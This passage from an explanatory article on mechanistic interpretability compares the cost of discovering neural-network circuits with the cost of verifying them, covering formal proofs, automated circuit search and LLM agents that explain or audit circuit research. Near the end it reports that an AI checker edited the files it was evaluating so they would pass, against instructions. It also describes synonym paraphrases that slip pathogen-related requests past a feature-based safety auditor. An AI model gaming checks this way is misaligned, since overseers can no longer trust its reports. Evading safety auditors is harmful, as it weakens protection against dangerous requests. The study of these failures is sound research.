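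If adding components never breaks a working circuit, testing single removals is enough to rule out a smaller working circuit inside the proposed one. Any smaller circuit lacks at least one of the proposed circuit's components. If it worked, adding back everything except that component would also give a working circuit, which the single-removal tests would have found. For a circuit with 26 components, 26 tests would then be enough, instead of up to 67 million. Hadad, Katz and Bassan proved that a circuit meeting both of their first two guarantees still meets them when components are added, provided the replacement range covers the input region and every mixture of activations in the range counts as possible. Average scores on language models generally don't behave this way, since adding a negative name mover to a circuit can lower its score.

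Their main algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing each component once, leaving it out if the guarantee still holds, so it needs one verification per component. A binary search needs far fewer but ensures only a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the sweep until no single removal works can take as many verifications as the square of the number of components. A fourth algorithm looks for small sets of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a member of every such set is the smallest possible circuit, but finding all the sets can take a very long time.

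The researchers compared the main algorithm with an otherwise identical search that tested each removal on sampled inputs. They used networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images from a taxiing aircraft). The components were neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others. "Robust" means a circuit agreed with the network throughout the input region.

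| Dataset | Time with sampling (seconds) | Robust circuits with sampling | Time with proof (seconds) | Robust circuits with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.31 | 19.2% | 612 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 | 27.6% | 991 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 9.5% | 180 | 100% |

The guarantee made the search roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower. The circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they had 19 components instead of 16. So good small circuits did exist, but the sampling-based search lacked a test that could tell them from bad ones. For replacement values, circuits found with zeros or averages were robust in 33% to 63% of cases, while the search with proofs again reached 100% and took between 3 and 90 minutes.

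If the CIFAR-10 network had 100 filters, these times imply that each verification took about 30 seconds, over 100 times as long as the entire search with samples. A person who finds a circuit by sampling and then wants a guarantee could therefore need far more computing for the check than for the discovery. One verification is still only a small fraction of the work in a search that proves every step.

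Hadad, Katz and Bassan acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantees in their paper also cover only small regions around chosen images, while the proofs about four numbers cover every possible input.

### Paying for the check in advance

In the four-number experiment, a checker without an explanation of the network needs 2⁴⁷ operations. With one, she can get a slightly weaker result in 2²⁵, but only because somebody has already worked out how the head behaves and turned that knowledge into a proof. Part of the work of discovery therefore shortens the check. Whether checking seems to take less effort than discovery depends partly on where we count the work of writing the proof, which is neither a search for a circuit nor a routine test of one.

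A checker can reuse a proof strategy on many networks, but only as far as they share a mechanism. Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and applied the resulting strategies to all 151 networks, then to another 604 that take different numbers of inputs. The explanation of the rearrangement task, however, had visible flaws in 45 of 100 networks, even though all 100 had the same design and training task.

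The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, builds its research around a similar division of labour, in which an explanation serves as advice to an algorithm that estimates how a network behaves. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding a sufficiently specific explanation is probably the main technical risk, while checking whether a behaviour occurs because of that explanation seems more achievable. *Competing with sampling* sets the target that the compute needed to find an explanation should grow at most in proportion to the compute used to train the network. If the two amounts were equal, training and explaining a model would take twice as much compute as training it alone. That would be an enormous amount of compute for discovery by the standards of circuit research, and ARC still only hopes to meet the target. *A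 Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into such advice.

### How often anyone needs a guarantee

Many uses of circuits don't need a claim about every input. For the four-number network, testing 18,445 random sequences, about one in 900 of all possible sequences, would estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of error. Most people would find that estimate more useful than certainty that the accuracy is at least 0.953. An estimate would also serve a researcher who wants to know which heads usually perform a task, or an engineer who wants to edit a common behaviour and can test the result.

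Somebody also has to define the inputs that a guarantee covers. This is easy for four numbers between 0 and 63 but much harder for ordinary language, where a region built from synonyms may leave out the sentences that cause errors and include mixtures of words that nobody could type.

Sampling works badly when failures are rare and serious. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing the disaster in random samples would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million samples in total. This method uses knowledge of the mechanism to estimate the probability of events that sampling would miss, but it isn't a proof, because the estimates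 could be slightly wrong.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that a network's expected output can be estimated without any samples. Their method approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation, and the advantage grew for rarer events. However, these networks had random weights. Training gives a network structure, and the method might need an explanation of that structure to account for it.

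The case for guarantees is stronger when someone is looking for inputs that fail. Ladner and Althoff describe an auditor who blocks requests when a model's features indicate that the text is about growing a pathogen. After a small paraphrase, the strongest features relate to workplace culture instead, and the request gets through. Across the five model families they tested, when one word was replaced with a synonym chosen to disrupt the features, the 20 strongest features before and after overlapped by only 0.37 to 0.79 on average. An attacker can try synonyms until one works, so a high average score on ordinary sentences gives the auditor little protection.

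## Whether discovery is still the expensive step when machines do it

Discovery clearly took a lot of work when people found circuits by hand. Programs now do much of the search, and researchers have begun using language models to propose what each part of a circuit does, so producing a hypothesis can now take less work than testing it properly.

### From hand searches to three passes

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the manual work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a score. They then decide how finely to divide the network. Finally, they patch one part after another to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need. They often repeat all three steps with slightly different choices. Such a circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating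 Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026).

The 2023 paper automated only the patching. Its backward search, called ACDC, tests the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small one at a time. On the Greater-Than task it kept 68 connections, all of which had already been found by hand. The search did not identify what any of the components did.

*MechRL* reran ACDC on ten behaviours and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per circuit, with an average of about 8,300. Each pass appears to cover a batch of 20 prompt pairs, since ACDC could not otherwise test thousands of connections in so few passes. If so, each circuit took roughly 68,000 to 399,000 single-prompt runs, the same order of magnitude as the average search in the audits by He and colleagues.

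*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which avoids the separate run for each connection by applying attribution patching's slope-based estimates to connections. The number of passes then depends only on the number of prompts (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). For 500 prompt pairs and 32,000 connections, the method needs about 1,500 passes instead of 16 million.

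The estimate is inaccurate when the output doesn't change in a straight line. A refinement called integrated gradients therefore averages the slope over several steps between the two inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested a five-step version in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They built circuits of ten sizes with each method and measured the average gap between the circuits' faithfulness and a perfect score, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02, integrated gradients 0.03 and random circuits 0.75. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, exact patching scored a much worse 0.49, while integrated gradients stayed at 0.03.

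Exact patching may have done badly there because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Although it takes more computing, exact patching didn't reliably find better circuits, and it was too slow to run on the larger models.

### Searches that learn, and searches that only watch

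*MechRL* trained a program by trial and error to delete connections from GPT-2 small, using twelve behaviours for practice. The trained program then took about 2,500 passes per circuit, about 5,800 fewer than ACDC. But training took about 600,000 passes, so the program would have to find about 104 circuits before the passes it saved matched those used in training. For behaviours outside the training set, the best results also needed about 40,000 further passes of tuning each, more than ACDC's whole search. ACDC also found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. *MechRL* claims only that a search procedure learned on some behaviours carries over to others, not that it reduces total computing.

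The same experiments show that the fast scores rank some important connections too low. The program started with the 3,000 connections that scored highest with integrated gradients, then pruned them. Of the connections it kept, 30% to 50% would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these made the circuit less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. Attribution scores are therefore good enough for making a shortlist, but confirming which connections matter still requires real interventions.

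CircuitLasso, introduced by Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, searches for circuits without interventions. It records activations while the model runs normally, then fits a regression that predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The connections with non-zero weights form the circuit. On 17 test cases with known circuits, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 33.7 for edge attribution patching and 49.1 for the version with integrated gradients. Its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 3.61 and 2.98 for the other two methods, respectively.

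Observation alone can't distinguish cause from coincidence. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words such as "himself" to a feature for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects, and they used ablation to test the circuits they found.

| Search method | Passes over the prompt set per circuit | Real interventions |
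|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3,401 to 19,940 | Used for every decision |
| Edge attribution patching | 2 forward and 1 backward | Needed afterwards to confirm the scores |
| The same with integrated gradients | About 5 times as many | Needed afterwards to confirm the scores |
| *MechRL* | About 2,500, plus training and any tuning | Used at every step, after a shortlist based on slopes |
| CircuitLasso | 1 forward, plus the regression | Needed afterwards to confirm the connections |

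Scoring every connection in GPT-2 small on 20 prompt pairs takes 60 passes, while Asiaee needed about 300 to certify the recovery score of a single 13-head circuit. This part of discovery now takes less computation than even an easy check. Putting a limit on what the fast scores missed, as Kramár and colleagues did, takes additional runs.

### Machines that explain the parts

A full circuit hypothesis includes each component's role, meaning what it does, as well as the connections between components. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models could work out these roles. They gave an agent called HyVE the known circuits of 84 small transformers, with 163 components in all. For each component, HyVE looks at activations and attention, proposes a role, then writes and runs an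 experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

The researchers ran HyVE with four different language models. In the table, "category" is how often HyVE chose the correct role from five general options, such as combining two signals. "Description" is the average quality, from 0 to 1, of its written account of each component. "Whole task" is how often it correctly identified what the complete circuit does.

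| Model | Category | Description | Whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The three commercial models cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit. The pattern of failures matters more here than the scores, which newer models will probably improve.

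The models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. For 17 sampled components, a human rater scored how well each hypothesis followed from what HyVE had observed, and the three commercial models all averaged 1.94 out of 2. Their test plans scored lower, at 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but often didn't test the whole hypothesis.

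One of the networks reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were x. An attention head computes this fraction by averaging over all earlier positions. HyVE's hypothesis was that the head collects the signals marking each x and turns them into a running fraction, and the planned test was to ablate the head. Ablation could show that the head matters, but not how it works. One description of the head, that it attends mainly to the x's, was wrong, and the planned ablation could not have exposed the mistake.

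People also find it hard to judge whether a test is adequate. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between two human raters on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was at least 0.80 for the quality of descriptions but only 0.37 to 0.46 for the quality of test plans.

These results don't show that the hypotheses were usually true, since a false hypothesis can follow from incomplete observations. But many first guesses must have been right, because accuracy on the whole task fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers removed the testing stage. On 31 of the circuits, they also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It matched HyVE's accuracy on the whole task but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining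 four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, but a reader could not tell from the final answers alone which ones had been tested causally.

Testing mattered more in a natural model, Llama 3 8B. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE ten of the model's components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Using Claude, HyVE described eight correctly and two partly correctly. Using Gemini, the best model at identifying whole tasks in the artificial networks, HyVE got one right and seven wrong, often because it described a signal that was only correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

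Claude first proposed that one head was the main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head changed nothing, so Claude rejected the idea and proposed that the head was a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell further than when it ablated only those two. Claude found this dormant component by checking its own claim, whereas a sweep of single ablations would have missed it.

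### Why matching a published answer proves little

The quickest way to check a machine's explanation is to compare it with one experts have already published. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six published circuit analyses with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over 4.5 rounds of proposing and testing. Its explanations often matched the experts', but so did those of a simpler system that received one fixed batch of experimental results and answered in a single step.

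Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This was easy to miss because Claude's output never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

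When the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results, both systems got much worse once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so they weren't relying on memory alone. With less noise, their scores hardly changed, which could mean that the models fell back on memory or that they could still read the results.

The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous token" head. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary passages of text after their agent couldn't find that pattern consistently. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that described the head accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

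As an alternative, they proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. The test separately exchanges the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies. It then scores a grouping by whether heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28.

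The 18 IOI heads in that experiment form 153 pairs, so two exchanges per pair on 40 prompts take about 12,000 runs. A circuit of 64 heads, the largest studied, takes about 161,000. The test checks only the grouping, so an agent could put every name mover in one group, describe that group incorrectly, and still get a perfect score.

### Two hours per report

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to check interpretability research. Three experts worked through 30 projects with a checklist, running the code, trying to reproduce the results and testing whether the findings carried over to new cases. They took an average of 2.2 hours per project. The average was 1.0 hour for machine-written replications of known results, 2.3 hours for machine-written studies of open questions, and 3.35 hours for projects by human researchers.

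Bai and colleagues also built an agent, MechEvalAgent, that follows the same checklist. It usually took less than 30 minutes for machine-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. One replication of the IOI study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the reported correlation of 0.66 came from only the first 20 examples, and the agent got 0.72 when it used all of them.

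The agent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items when it could run the code. When it had only the written report, or could read the code but not run it, average agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it marked too many items as failures. A person who reads many machine-written reports without rerunning anything may be in a similar position.

The 51 extra problems are probably not all serious. The researchers ran the agent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, which tends to raise the number of problems found. The agent and the experts disagreed most about whether repeated code counted as redundant, which has little to do with whether a circuit hypothesis is true. Only one expert reviewed each project, so a second might have found some of the 51.

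### When few hypotheses are true

Suppose that a check takes 100 runs and that one in every 100 machine-written hypotheses is true. Somebody has to check 100 hypotheses on average to find a true one, so each confirmed hypothesis takes

100 runs × 100 hypotheses = 10,000 runs

even though every single check was quick. In general, the cost of one confirmed hypothesis is the cost of a check divided by the share of hypotheses that are true.

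Errors in the checks make this worse. If each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, about five of the 99 pass along with the true one, so only about one in six hypotheses that pass is true. The table assumes that true hypotheses always pass.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Runs per true hypothesis at 100 runs per check | Share of passes that are true, 5% error | Share of passes that are true, 0.1% error |
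|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 200 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 2% | 50% |

In the betting tests that Asiaee used, lowering the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% takes only about 2.3 times as many runs. The gambler has to reach 1,000 dollars instead of 20, but the winnings multiply.

Rejecting a false hypothesis may also take much less work than confirming a true one. He and colleagues dismissed most pairs of heads after two failed trials each. If all 99 false hypotheses could be rejected that quickly, finding the true one would take 99 × 2 + 100 = 298 runs instead of 10,000. But a search program has usually removed the obvious failures already, and the remaining false hypotheses may be close to the threshold, where they can take thousands of runs to reject.

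Nobody knows what share of machine-written circuit hypotheses are correct in general, and one in 100 is only an illustration. HyVE's best model identified 83% of whole tasks, so the share is far higher for small networks with known circuits. It could be much lower for open questions about large models, where a plausible explanation is easy to write.

The calculation is least favorable when humans do the checking. If checking a report takes 2.2 hours and one report in 100 is sound, finding each sound result takes 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks. An agent that produces reports for a dollar or two each could keep many experts busy, and cheaper reports would only add to the backlog. If writers face no penalty for false reports, the share of true ones may also fall.

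### Letting machines run the checks

Machines can do the checking too, which is a good reason to expect it to stay easy. An agent can rerun an experiment overnight, repeat it on new prompts and reject most of the failures before a person sees them. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the problems that experts found. Suppose a machine removes the same share of flawed reports. If only one of 100 reports is sound, about 24 would remain, and a person could check those in about 52 hours instead of 220 for all 100.

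This is probably right for the parts of a check that take little judgement. Once somebody has registered a claim, a set of interventions and a stopping rule, running the test requires no opinion about the result. But the estimate depends on the machine letting every sound report through, which a strict machine wouldn't do. A rule that rejected every project with any reproducibility failure would have rejected more than 90% of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined.

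A machine checker can also be too lenient. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to make them pass, despite being told not to. Restricted file access and stricter instructions mostly stopped this, but the agent still tended to judge projects favorably when a checklist item was ambiguous. If the checker and the researcher are the same model, or learned from the same papers, they may also share mistakes. Claude and GPT-5, for example, had both memorized the IOI circuit.

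That leaves people with fewer but harder checks. Of the 87 problems the experts found, the agent missed 20, and Bai and colleagues say these mostly involved interpretation and scope. In a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages, the report gave a neuron a support score of +0.13 for the whole task, but the score came from translation alone. Rerunning the code would have produced the same score, so catching the error required comparing the report's claim with what the experiment had measured.
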